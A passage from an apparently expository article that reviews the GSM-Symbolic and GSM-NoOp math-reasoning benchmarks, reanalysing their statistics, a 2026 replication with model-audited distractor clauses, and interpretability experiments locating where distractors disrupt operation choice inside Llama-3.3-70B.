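| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues stress that accuracy falls faster and faster as clauses are added. If each clause added one step with a fixed chance of success, accuracy in each column would be the previous column's accuracy times the same factor. For Gemma2-9b-it the factors are 0.94, 0.86 and 0.61. But the clauses are not equally hard. In the phone call example, the P2 clause requires the solver to check a condition and then work out a percentage. The researchers acknowledge that one more clause does not always mean exactly one more step. The decline is also not universal, since o1-preview, a reasoning-trained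 model, did as well on P2 as on the easiest version.

Training on harder problems did not help much. The researchers trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 P1 problems made from separate templates, and it got slightly better at P1 and worse at P2.

### The case for pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They think models instead match problems to similar ones seen in training, which goes beyond memorizing words because a model can match fairly abstract steps. They conclude that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning." Their evidence is the spread of the scores, the drop from the original problems to the variants, and the results on GSM-NoOp, a set of problems with misleading extra clauses from the same paper.

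The spread is weak evidence because, as the ICLR Blogposts analysis points out, a model that sometimes slips in its arithmetic will score differently on different sets, and the variation in GSM-Symbolic is no larger than chance would produce. In the first table, it is smaller than that for every model. Chance also explains at least part of the growth in spread on P1 and P2, since chance variation is largest when accuracy is near 50%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the formula for chance variation predicts a rise from 3.8 points on GSM-Symbolic to 5.0 on P2, while the measured spread rose from 3.4 to 6.3.

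In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that chance is the wrong standard because a solver should either always solve a question or always fail it, depending on whether they understand it, whatever names it contains. The 50 scores would then be almost identical. This is a fair description of an ideal solver, and their data show that Gemma2-9b isn't one. The measured spreads lie between the ideal solver's zero and the chance value. This is consistent with a model that solves some questions reliably and others only some of the time, which is a much weaker finding than an inability to reason.

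### Why 50 variants are not 50 tests

Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 100 templates, whatever the numbers, and never solves the other 20. It gets 4,000 of the 5,000 variants right. The usual formula for 5,000 independent questions gives a standard error of 0.6 points. But after the first variant of each template, the other 49 add no information about the model. The experiment has effectively sampled 100 questions, so the standard error is 4 points.

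Real models are less extreme. When Długosz and colleagues reran the test, Gemma-2-27b-it got either all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong on 56 of the 100 questions. Phi-2, a much weaker model, did so on 16.

A second limit remains however many variants are used, because the model answers each original question only once. Its score on the originals therefore has the error of a 100-question test. Mirzadeh and colleagues ignore this error in their significance test, which compares the average of the 50 set scores with the original score as if the original score were exact. By that test, Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors. Including the error in the original score reduces this to fewer than two.

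The ICLR Blogposts analysis used a test that allows for this error and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants: Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1. Llama3-8b did significantly better. Testing for a general decline is harder because many of the models are versions of one another. With one model from each of seven families, the evidence for such a decline was borderline (*p* = 0.047 with the largest models and 0.078 with the smallest). Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions.

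Two of the four significant results may be clerical errors. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same average on the variants (25.6%) and the same spread to two decimal places, even though they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b match in the same way. Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so the table probably repeats one model's variant scores in the other's row. In Długosz and colleagues' rerun, Gemma-7b barely dropped (48.0% to 47.7%), and Llama3-8b did worse on the variants instead of better.

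### The 2026 re-analysis

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 21 open models. They did not test the OpenAI models or any model above 27 billion parameters. They also did not test problems with distractors, so their results don't apply to GSM-NoOp.

Their statistical tool is a mixed model, which estimates the effect of being a variant while allowing every question its own difficulty:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,V + u_t$$

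*P* is the chance of a correct answer, and *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds. *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The random effect $u_t$ is the same for an original and its 50 variants, and it is low if the question is hard. Because of this term, 50 failures on one hard question count mainly as evidence that the question is hard, rather than as 50 separate pieces of evidence that variants are hard.

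The key number is *b*, usually reported as the odds ratio $e^b$, where 1 means no change. For phi-2 the odds ratio is 0.23, so a question that the model had a 50% chance of solving in its original form drops to about 19% as a variant. A question with a 99% chance drops only to about 96%.

To estimate how much *b* could vary by chance, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with replacement, and refitted the model. They repeated this 2,000 times. Drawing whole templates instead of single answers keeps the variants of each question together. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun with newer models, uses the same kind of resampling for its error bars.

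The eight models that changed significantly all did worse on the variants:

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjusting for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| gemma-2b | 19 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| gemma-2-9b | 69 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
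| Mathstral-7B | 82 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

Testing 20 models at a 5% threshold should produce about one false positive even if no model really changed. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only phi-2's change remains significant.

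The other models may also be affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. With only 100 originals, a true drop of that size will often fail to reach significance in a single model. The consistency is suggestive, but the 19 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be a little easier than their variants, scores will tend to drop for all the models.

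The larger numbers in the variants are one reason to think so. To measure the burden on a model, Długosz and colleagues add up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

Each extra digit adds about 1 to the total. The two versions of the toy question work out as follows:

$$\gamma_{\text{Sophie}} = \log_{10}31 + \log_{10}8 + \log_{10}9 + \log_{10}62 = 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 = 5.14$$

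$$\gamma_{\text{Valeria}} = \log_{10}71 + \log_{10}47 + \log_{10}30 + \log_{10}238 = 1.85 + 1.67 + 1.48 + 2.38 = 7.38$$

For phi-2, each additional unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so the difference of 2.24 in γ between Sophie's and Valeria's questions multiplies the odds by 0.54. If phi-2 had a 60% chance with Sophie's numbers, it would have about a 45% chance with Valeria's, not counting any other effect of the changed text. The formula is crude because it ignores fractions and numbers written as words. It also ignores the kind of operation, so it gives the same score to an easy addition and a hard division.

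When the researchers added γ to the mixed model, the difference between originals and variants stopped being significant for four of the eight language models. They take this to mean that number size accounts for half of the remaining cases. The odds ratios support a weaker claim. A result can stop being significant with very little change in the estimate, and gemma-2b's odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. Of the four, only Phi-3.5-mini's effect shrank much.

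### Harder arithmetic

If larger numbers cause the drop, it should disappear when a computer does the calculations. Długosz and colleagues tried the eight models with four new prompt formats. Two required short Python programs. The other two used ordinary language. One of these reworded the worked solutions, and the other divided each solution into "Given", "To find" and "Solution". Here are the scores for five of the models on three of the four formats, with the originals first and the variants second.

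| Model | Standard prompt | Reworded | Given / To find / Solution | Short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60 → 39.7 | 45 → 37.0 | 63 → 46.0 | 63 → 66.6 |
| gemma-2b | 19 → 12.0 | 21 → 10.9 | 12 → 14.5 | 14 → 13.4 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69 → 61.1 | 67 → 61.5 | 72 → 71.2 | 68 → 65.8 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 → 75.1 | 73 → 68.7 | 78 → 77.7 | 75 → 78.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55 → 47.4 | 21 → 16.6 | 16 → 13.2 | 48 → 55.1 |

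Phi-2 fits the arithmetic explanation well. Its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% when it wrote programs, and the drop vanished. It evidently knew which operations to perform and then got them wrong. (It also left many answers blank under the standard prompt, so arithmetic may not be the whole story.)

For Phi-3.5-mini, the ICLR Blogposts analysis used its curve for addition errors to estimate how often the model would get all three sums in the toy question right. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference would account for most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test, although one template may not be typical. The same calculation for Llama3-8b-instruct gives a difference of only 0.8 points.

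Stronger models lose little accuracy to arithmetic errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For a problem with three equations, that difference would lower accuracy by less than 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. On P2, 97.1% of its equations were correct. Even with eight equations per problem, arithmetic errors alone would leave accuracy at about 79%, far above the actual 41.8%.

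In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) ran the same check on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with 1,000 variants and their originals. The model tried to solve them using an ordinary chain of thought, a single program, or a series of short programs whose results it saw along the way.

| Method | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Drop (points) | Right on the original only | Right on the variant only |
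|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step programs | 96.4 | 95.0 | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Running code did not remove the drop, so arithmetic slips are unlikely to be its cause in this model. But the drop is tiny, and the differences between the methods are not significant (*p* = 0.096). The significance test also wrongly treats the answers as independent. On one question about corn and cannoli, the program-writing methods solved nearly all copies of the original but failed 9 of its 11 variants. That template alone may account for more than a quarter of the 31 cases in which the single-program method solved only the original.

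Kutakh also describes a question that all three methods failed every time. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers grow 12 inches wide, she leaves 1.5 feet between plants, she owns 17 already, and new ones cost $6. The official answer of $342 to fill the bed comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which leaves no room for the flowers. The model answered about $162, which allows 2.5 feet per plant. Kutakh takes this as a failure of understanding, but the model's reading seems better than the official one. A template copies a fault like this into all 50 variants, but the original question has it too, so the fault lowers both scores and probably adds little to the drop.

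### Memorized test questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that one reason scores on the originals are so often at the high end may be contamination, meaning that a model saw the originals in training. Contamination would also explain why new names matter less than new numbers. A memorized answer is still correct if Sophie becomes Valeria, but not if her 31 blocks become 71. But the same pattern would appear if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, so comparing names with numbers can't separate the two explanations.

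Comparing prompt formats gives a better clue. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the four new formats. Under the standard prompt, larger numbers did not detectably hurt two of these five, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, and Długosz and colleagues see no explanation for their drop other than patterns learned in training. The eight familiar examples in the standard prompt may help a model recall a question it has seen before. The results for Phi-3.5-mini, which is not one of the five, also fit this idea. With reworded examples, its accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on the original questions but only from 79.4% to 72.8% on the variants, so it lost mainly its advantage on the questions it could have seen before.

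The researchers admit that they can't rule out plain sensitivity to format. For example, Llama-3-8B's drop was no longer statistically significant in the reworded format because the model did badly on everything. It solved only 21% of the original problems and often gave no answer, so the smaller drop means little.

Contamination can also hide a drop in accuracy. Kutakh notes that GSM-Symbolic was public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ended in February 2025, so the model may have seen the variants as well. Later researchers tested for memorized methods more directly by altering hard problems so that the old method fails.

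### Keeping track of values

A model could also fail at what cognitive scientists call binding, which means linking values to the objects they belong to. Długosz and colleagues give an example from a question about a conference with 29 engineers and 15 artists. A quarter of the people leave, 27 engineers stay, and the question is how many artists remain. The answer is six, because 11 people departed and only two of them were engineers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly listed 27 as the number of engineers who stayed, but then subtracted it from the 11 people who had departed. It ended up with −1 artists and answered that the question must contain an error.

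The researchers' main evidence for weak binding is gemma-2b. Its drop in accuracy from the original problems to the variants remained when they reworded the examples, but disappeared when the format made it list the given quantities first. They suggest that the list reduced how much the model had to track. This is hard to believe because the gap closed mostly through worse performance on the originals. The model went from 19 correct originals to 12, while its score on the variants rose by only 2.5 points.

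Weak binding also can't explain a drop by itself. Valeria's question has as many quantities to keep track of as Sophie's, so a model that mixes up quantities should do badly on both. It would do worse on Valeria's only if larger numbers are harder to keep track of, or if it has already learned the answer to Sophie's.

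## Adding a clause that seems to matter: GSM-NoOp and its 2026 audit

Changing the names and numbers in a problem lowers most models' scores by only a few points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added distractors that look relevant, called NoOp ("no operation") clauses, to the GSM-Symbolic templates. They called the resulting set GSM-NoOp.

In GSM-NoOp's best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The question is how many he has in all. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The Los Angeles Times column *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think* (2024) opened with this problem and told readers who got 190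 that they had done as well as the average grade-school child, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had not tested any children.

They also published two failures by OpenAI's reasoning-trained models:

| Problem | NoOp clause | Correct answer | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19. How much should he pay now? | assuming that, due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year | $291 | $261.90 (o1-preview) |
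| Ten loaves cost $9 each and ten muffins $3 each. How much more do the loaves cost? | if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins | $60 | $39 (o1-preview and o1-mini) |

The inflation error is the clearest of the three. o1-preview calculated what everything cost last year, labeled it as last year's cost, and then gave that total as what Liam should pay now. The donation problem is less clear-cut because "if we plan to donate" appears where a question normally states a condition to use, so comparing only the loaves and muffins left after the donation is an understandable misreading.

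Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tend to turn words into operations. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. The researchers suspect that models subtract the small fruit because similar sentences in their training problems called for subtraction.

### The size of the drops

The table compares accuracy on the ordinary GSM-Symbolic variants with accuracy on GSM-NoOp. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

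| Model | GSM-Symbolic (%) | GSM-NoOp (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 41.1 | 16.2 | 24.9 | 1.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 7.2 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 6.2 |
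| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 3.1 |

Chance can't explain drops this large. Even if all 50 variants of a template counted as a single question, the smallest drop in the table, o1-preview's, would be 15 ± 10 points. The paper's headline drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and matches Phi-3-mini's fall from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set to 18.0%, a relative drop of 78%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that newer models declined more than older ones. This is partly inevitable when the decline is measured in percentage points, since a model like Gemma-2b, which solved only 8.2% of the problems without the added clause, could drop by at most 8.2 points. The trend reverses among the strongest models, where o1-preview lost half as many points as GPT-4o.

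None of the 25 models is newer than September 2024. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, released the GSM-Symbolic problems but never GSM-NoOp, so outsiders can't check how many of the added clauses were really irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe general checks on their templates, but not how they wrote the clauses or judged them irrelevant.

### Worked examples as a cure

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to cure the failure by replacing the eight solved problems in their standard prompt with one of two other sets:

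- Eight variants of the same question without the clause, so that the model saw the right steps eight times before it met the clause.
- Eight different GSM-NoOp problems, each with a solution that ignores its clause.

Neither fix worked for Llama3-8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with the GSM-NoOp examples. Some models that were much weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot after seeing eight variants of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this very notable but don't explain it.

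The eight variants were expected to show that the clause was irrelevant, but they could have had the opposite effect. A reader who has solved the same kiwi problem eight times, then sees a ninth version with a remark about small kiwis, may well conclude that the remark is the point of the exercise. The GSM-NoOp examples are a fairer test because they show eight times that such clauses don't count. If a model still uses the clause after that, the error is harder to excuse, though the reported evidence comes from two small models.

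Mirzadeh and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can't fix the problem, but their fine-tuning experiment used problems with an extra step rather than distractors. Researchers who trained small models on distractors, including Yang and colleagues with GSM-DC, mostly saw improvements on similar problems.

### The 2026 replication

A replication appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026, and Benjamin Sturgeon published its audited problems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Without the original clauses, the replicators had to make their own:

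1. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each of the 100 templates. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, wrote a clause for each. It had the three published GSM-NoOp problems as a guide and an instruction to avoid ambiguity. After the replicators threw out malformed results, 945 problems remained.
2. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 each labeled every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.
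3. The replicators kept only the problems whose clause GPT-5.5 had labeled truly irrelevant. They chose GPT-5.5 because it comes from a different family of models than the one that wrote the clauses.

The replicators kept only 117 of the 945 problems (12.4%) and excluded the others because a reasonable solver might use the added clause in the calculation.

They then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the version of GPT-4o available when the original paper came out. As in the original test, the prompt contained eight worked examples from GSM8K. On the unaudited problems, accuracy fell by what the replicators describe as almost exactly the original drop, which was 32 points for GPT-4o. On the audited problems, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

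Here are four of the clauses, slightly reworded:

| Clause | What the problem asks | GPT-5.5's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The store gives 15% off for purchases of 50 or more anchors. | the cost of a purchase that doesn't qualify | irrelevant, kept |
| In February, Luis took 3 unpaid days off. | a total for a later period | irrelevant, kept |
| A later review found that 3 of Qasim's baskets were 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. | a points total | ambiguous, removed |
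| Last month they were on sale for €12 each. | a calculation for which the problem also gives another price | ambiguous, removed |

The clause about Qasim clearly had to be removed. If three of his baskets were worth a point less than the problem first stated, his total changes, and a model that adjusts the total is correct.

The audit's reason for removing the sale price is much less obvious. Last month's price is as irrelevant to today's cost as Luis's days off in February are to a later month, yet the audit kept the days off. Liam's inflation clause, which is also about a past price, might well have failed the same audit.

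### The argument from relevance

The replicators conclude that the models used the added clauses because it was reasonable to think they mattered. If a problem mentions that some of the apricots on a tree are unusually small, the obvious reason would seem to be that the solver should leave them out.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the principle behind this argument. In his account, listeners assume that a speaker is being cooperative, which includes following the maxim of relation, "be relevant". A listener who hears an apparently pointless remark will therefore look for a reading that makes it relevant.

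Applied to Oliver's kiwis, the inference is that a cooperative speaker wouldn't mention the small ones if they counted like any others, because the remark would then be irrelevant to the count. So the small kiwis probably don't count, and Oliver has 185. The word "but" supports this reading, since it suggests that the remark somehow qualifies the number before it.

The inference is stronger for math problems because few contain numbers that the solution doesn't use. In the training problems for *DAGGER* (2026), a method for handling distractors in math problems, GPT-4.1 found an average of 0.21 naturally occurring distractors per problem, so at least 79% of the problems had none. A solver who expects every number in a problem like these to matter will usually be right.

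However, this fact supports Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation just as well. They attribute the failures partly to training problems that contained only the necessary information, and a model that learned from such problems to use every number would also answer 185. A problem that explicitly rules the clause out would help distinguish this habit from a reasonable inference, because a solver making the inference should then ignore the clause, while one following the habit would still use its number.

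By this standard, the relevance defense works better for some of the published failures than for others. Oliver's problem asks how many kiwis he has, so 190 is the better answer, but a solver could defend 185 as the number of kiwis worth counting. Liam's problem asks what he should pay "now". A cooperative reader might take the remark about inflation as background or as a trap, but no assumption about relevance justifies using last year's prices, so o1-preview's answer of $261.90 is wrong.

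The defense also depends on the setting. Teachers sometimes put unnecessary numbers into tests on purpose, and a test-taker who knows this has less reason to assume that a stray remark is relevant. It takes experiments to determine whether people make the inference that the replicators attribute to the models.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The weakest part of the replication is its filter. The replicators used a language model to judge whether each clause was relevant, which is close to the judgment that GSM-NoOp tests. If the auditing model misclassifies an irrelevant clause as one that might matter, it will label the clause ambiguous, and the clause drops out of the test.

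The drop could therefore have disappeared because the discarded questions were unfair, with truly ambiguous clauses, or because they were hard, with irrelevant but tempting ones. Both explanations are probably partly right, since Qasim's baskets fit the first and last month's sale price fits the second. One of the surviving clauses, that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, hardly suggests any operation.

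The auditors also agreed poorly. The replicators report a kappa of 0.32. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of clauses on which the auditors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus kept 36%. If kappa refers to the choice to keep or discard a clause, $p_e$ is about 0.61 and $p_o$ is about 0.73.

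The low kappa weakens the result less than it seems to. On the same assumption, Opus kept about 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, plus well over 200 others, so the auditors would differ mainly in how strict they were. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the clauses Opus kept, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's extreme strictness. But this check is not very independent, because Opus was auditing clauses that an Opus model had written, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the three models tested.

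The kept set has only 117 problems, but that is enough for the main finding. If GPT-4o had still lost 32 points, it would have failed about 37 more problems, whereas a 2-point drop is only two or three. The set is too small to rule out a modest effect, because the margin of error at 95% accuracy is about 4 points in either direction.

The replicators acknowledge that their model-written clauses may be easier than Apple's or otherwise different. They take the similar drop on the unaudited problems as evidence that the two sets are alike. This is weak evidence, because a set full of clauses that change the answer, like the one about Qasim, could produce the same drop as a set of tempting clauses that leave it unchanged. The replication also covers only one model from the original study and none of the small open models, which had the largest drops.

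Unlike Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper, the post has not been peer reviewed. But anyone can download the post's problems and code and dispute individual labels, which nobody can do with GSM-NoOp.

### Clauses chosen by hand

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, also rebuilt GSM-NoOp, mainly to find where in the network the errors arise. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers chose one by hand. The clause had to leave the correct calculation unchanged and be plausible enough to distract. The researchers added the clause to every variant of the template and checked a random sample of the results.

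They also built two control sets in which the added text is a neutral description, one with the same number as the NoOp clause and one with no number. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for three open models, which wrote out their steps but were given no worked examples.

| Model | Neutral text, no number | Neutral text, same number | NoOp clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
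| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |

Extra text alone did almost no harm. An extra number did a little harm, and a number in a sentence that suggested an operation did much more. So the effect doesn't always disappear with careful selection, though a reader of the replication might think it does.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the researchers selected for different things. The replicators threw out any clause that a reasonable solver might use, while Qu and Gomes threw out clauses that were too easy to ignore. A remark about small kiwis would probably pass Qu and Gomes's test, since it is plausible and doesn't change the official calculation. Their problems may therefore contain the same kind of ambiguity the replicators complain about. The tested models also differ, since all three of Qu and Gomes's date from 2024 and two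 of the replicators' three are newer.

Both the original study and this one tested Gemma-2-9B, which lost 57 points with Mirzadeh and colleagues' clauses and 30 with Qu and Gomes's. The prompts also differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the size of a NoOp drop depends heavily on the choice of clauses. A figure like "up to 65%" therefore reflects the clauses used as much as the model tested.

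### What would settle it

A decisive test would have several people, rather than models, solve each problem with its clause included, without seeing any model's answer. The researchers would keep every clause that left nearly everyone's answer unchanged, however tempting it looked. This would remove the clause about Qasim's baskets without also removing every clause that is difficult for a model. If Apple released the original GSM-NoOp, researchers could test its clauses the same way.

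In half of the problems, the test should also make clear that the added clause doesn't affect the answer, for instance by saying that small kiwis count too. If models use the clause because its inclusion suggests that the questioner wants it used, the drop should nearly vanish in that half. A general warning that some details don't matter would be a weaker version of the same test. Shi and colleagues found that such a warning helped only a little, but they tested it on a 2022 model with a different kind of distractor.

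The replicators followed the original paper in scoring only the last number in a response. A response of "190, or 185 if you leave out the small ones" therefore fails, although it shows a better understanding of the problem than an answer of 190 that doesn't mention the ambiguity.

Finally, the test would need many more separate problems, given to both 2024 models and current ones. Suppose a clause makes a model fail 5% of the problems and solve another 2% that it would otherwise have failed, for a net drop of 3 points. Researchers would need about 600 problems, each from its own template, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

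## Where a distractor acts inside a model

Comparing a model's answers can show that a NoOp clause lowers accuracy, but not where in the model the error arises. Qu and Gomes looked for where this happens in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model whose internal states researchers can read and change. The model answered 78% of their re-created NoOp problems correctly, compared with 95% without the added clauses. Qu and Gomes conclude that the clause disrupts one stage of an otherwise orderly procedure, when the model chooses which operations to use.

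### Parts and tools

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and each layer adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as the channel through which all layers communicate. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token to another, for instance from the 44 in Oliver's kiwi problem to the place where the answer will appear. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately.

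A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as whether a problem mentions ducks, from a model's internal states. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its limitations in *Probing Classifiers*. The main limitation here is that a successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses.

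Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some of its states with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, those states carry information about the landmark that the model uses to answer.

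### Choosing an operation before calculating

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had already used patching on simpler problems. The paper separates finding the right formula from calculating its value. If Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes, the formula is 12 × 50/60 and the value is 10. Without a chain of thought, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models were better at finding formulas than at calculating their values. Writing out steps raised accuracy in four models by an average of 58.7 points on the calculations, but by only 6.7 on formulas with letters instead of numbers.

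Inside Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, the operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers at 15 and 16, and the calculation at 18. One experiment paired a problem solved by 5 + 3 = 8 with one solved by 11 − 7 = 4. When the researchers copied the state at layer 14 from the first problem into the second, the model's answer shifted toward 18, because it now added its own numbers, 11 and 7. Copying the state at layer 18 changed the answer to 8, the first problem's answer. The researchers could also copy operations from problems that contained only letters, so the model must represent operations partly independently of the numbers.

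Cheng and colleagues suggest that drops on altered problems may come from arithmetic errors instead of faulty reasoning. That could explain part of the drop on GSM-Symbolic, where the numbers are often larger, but it doesn't fit GSM-NoOp. A model that answers 185 kiwis has subtracted correctly, but it shouldn't have subtracted. These models were also far from reliable with formulas, since Llama-3 8B got only 45.7% of the letter versions of GSM8K problems right.

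### Four stages on one problem

Qu and Gomes divide solving a word problem into four stages, partly inspired by theories of how people do it. They illustrate the stages with a GSM8K problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she makes a day.

| Stage | Result for Janet's eggs | Last layer | Main evidence |
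|---|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | *x* produced, *y* and *z* used up, the rest sold at *u* each | 22 | Probe accuracy for names and story words falls from 78% to 53%, about chance |
| Operation planning | (*x* − *y* − *z*) × *u* | 36 | Patching |
| Operand binding | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 | Probe accuracy for the numbers jumps from chance to 77% |
| Computation | 18 | 80 | Probe accuracy for the answer climbs from chance to 93% |

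The boundaries come from comparing the model's states just before it answers different problems. At layers 22 and 36, the states for problems from different templates became less alike, while those for variants of the same template stayed as similar as before. At layer 40 the states for the variants also began to differ, which makes sense if their different numbers enter the state there. By layer 80 the states for all the problems had moved further apart.

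There is no probe result for operation planning because a plan can be written correctly in more than one way. Janet's plan, for example, could also be (*x* − (*y* + *z*)) × *u*. Qu and Gomes instead used pairs of problems in which one needs an extra operation and the other has harmless padding of the same length. They gave the model the harder problem with a written solution that left out the extra step, then replaced the state at the solution's last token with the matching state from the easier problem. If that state already contained the easier problem's plan, the model should treat the solution as complete and give its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, this effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36.

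The probe results are limited to problems that the model solved without writing any steps, and it can solve only 24% of GSM-Symbolic that way. When it did write steps, the change at layer 22 remained, but the later changes were smaller or came earlier, because the written solution already contained the numbers and the answer. However, the same four layers appeared on SVAMP, a set of word problems from Patel and colleagues, without any adjustment.

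### Rescuing a failed problem

To find where the NoOp clause does its damage, Qu and Gomes collected 346 pairs of problems from 25 templates. In each pair, the model failed the NoOp version but solved a version with a harmless filler clause containing the same number. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the filler version and save the residual stream at every token of the question.
2. Run the NoOp version, but at one chosen layer overwrite the question's states with the saved ones.
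3. Let the model write its solution, and measure the log-probability it gives to the final answer.
4. Repeat this for each layer.

The size of the rescue is

$$\rho = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{NoOp}}}{\ell_{\text{filler}} - \ell_{\text{NoOp}}}$$

where each $\ell$ is a log-probability. For example, if the answer's log-probability is −4.1 in the NoOp run, −0.1 in the filler run and −2.1 after patching, then $\rho = 2/4 = 0.5$. A value of 1 is a complete rescue and 0 is none.

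The rescue was complete through layer 22 and had nearly vanished by layer 36, where $\rho$ was 0.10.

The early success is unsurprising, since replacing the whole question in the lowest layers is almost the same as giving the model the filler problem. From layer 36 on, inserting a clean copy of the question no longer works, because the relevant information from the distracted version has already passed to the tokens after the question.

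They seem to have taken information about the operations. When Qu and Gomes patched between problems that differed by one operation, the effect faded over the same layers, to 0.21 at layer 36. When the problems differed only in their numbers, the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39 and then dropped to 0.26 at layer 40. So the clause behaves like a change in the required operations, which matches the written errors. In Oliver's problem, the models added a subtraction rather than confusing 44 with 58.

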